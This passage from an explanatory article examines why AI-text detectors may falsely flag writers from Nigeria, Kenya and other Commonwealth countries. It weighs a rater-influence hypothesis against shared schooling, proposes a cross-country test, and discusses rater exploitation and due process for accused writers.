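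The result is evidence against the broad claim that Pangram cannot handle literary prose from Commonwealth countries, but it is much weaker evidence about any one disputed story. Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes if it checks enough texts. The 2026 prize received 7,806 entries, and if people had written all of them, a 1 per cent error rate would have put 78 innocent writers under suspicion.

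### Chooi's prediction

Chooi suggests that detectors may be biased because of who rated the models. If tuning moves a chatbot's English towards that of its raters, writing by people who share the raters' variety will look more like the chatbot's, and detectors will more often mistake it for the chatbot's. He proposes running detectors on collections of writing in different varieties of English to see whether the error rate is higher for the varieties associated with raters.

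His own measurements of Llama 2 only weakly support this prediction, because tuning didn't bring the model closer to Nigerian writing in absolute terms.

A high error rate on Nigerian or Kenyan text also wouldn't identify the cause, because the shared-schooling explanation predicts the same result wherever the raters live. The test would have to include countries that have British-style schooling or many raters, but not both. Jamaica inherited British colonial schooling but isn't mentioned in accounts of where companies found raters. The Philippines supplies many raters, but its schools follow American conventions.

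| Human texts from before ChatGPT | False accusations if raters' English is the cause | False accusations if schooling is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian and Kenyan | More than for American texts | More than for American texts |
| Philippine | More | About the same |
| Jamaican | About the same | More |
| New Zealand | About the same | About the same |

The texts would have to be of the same kind in every country, since a detector might treat a letter and a legal brief differently. Both predictions could be true, in which case Nigerian and Kenyan writers would have the highest rate. The International Corpus of English would be a convenient source, because its Kenyan and Nigerian texts date from long before ChatGPT, so any that a detector flagged would be a false positive. Telling an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 2 per cent would take about 590 texts from each country.

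### Whether anyone has wronged the raters

In Hern's view, companies exploit the same workers twice. The companies pay them little to train a chatbot, and its success then gives readers a reason to distrust the workers' own writing.

If Juzek and Ward's explanation is right, and people pick up words from chatbots, then badly paid raters in insecure jobs are also helping to change English around the world. This would be true even if their variety of English had no effect and they chose "intricate" only because they were in a hurry. But they have no say in the change, because a rater choosing between two answers doesn't know which words will spread and can't object when they do.

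Nobody has yet shown that the raters' own English shaped the chatbot's, as Hern's second injury requires, or that their choices did, as the influence that follows from Juzek and Ward's account requires. That influence would be smaller if the cause were a faulty reward model or text copied from another chatbot. The raters may also not be the people Hern had in mind, since many of OpenAI's surveyed raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

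Other complaints don't depend on whether raters influenced the English that chatbots write. The pay that Perrigo documented in Nairobi would be just as low without that influence. The Pan African Review objects that companies rely on African workers for hidden labour while publishers and schools doubt that African writers wrote their own work. That could be unjust even if there were no connection between the workers and the writers.

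The cause matters more for deciding what to do about the problem. If raters' English makes chatbots resemble Nigerians, a developer could recruit raters more widely or train the resemblance away. If schooling is responsible, changing the raters would do little for Olang', and the people who judge his writing would need to be more careful. Repeating the imprint theory as fact can also harm Nigerian writers, because a reader who believes that chatbots write like Nigerians has one more reason to suspect that a Nigerian's work was written by a chatbot.

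James O'Sullivan, quoted in Global Voices, argues that a screenshot from a detector and a social media post shouldn't be enough to publicly name someone as a fraud. He says the writers most at risk are those whose style overlaps with machine prose for reasons unrelated to AI. The Pan African Review argues that investigators should examine drafts, research files and correspondence, and that penalties based on a detector's score alone should be forbidden. Drafts helped to clear Nazir and Kundizeza, but eleven drafts did not satisfy Mertens's agent.

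Pupils have less chance to defend themselves. Global Voices relays the account of a secondary school student in Trinidad whose school runs coursework through an AI checker and sets a limit on the score. When she hands in a perfect paper, the checker flags it as machine-written. She now makes mistakes on purpose and loses marks for them.
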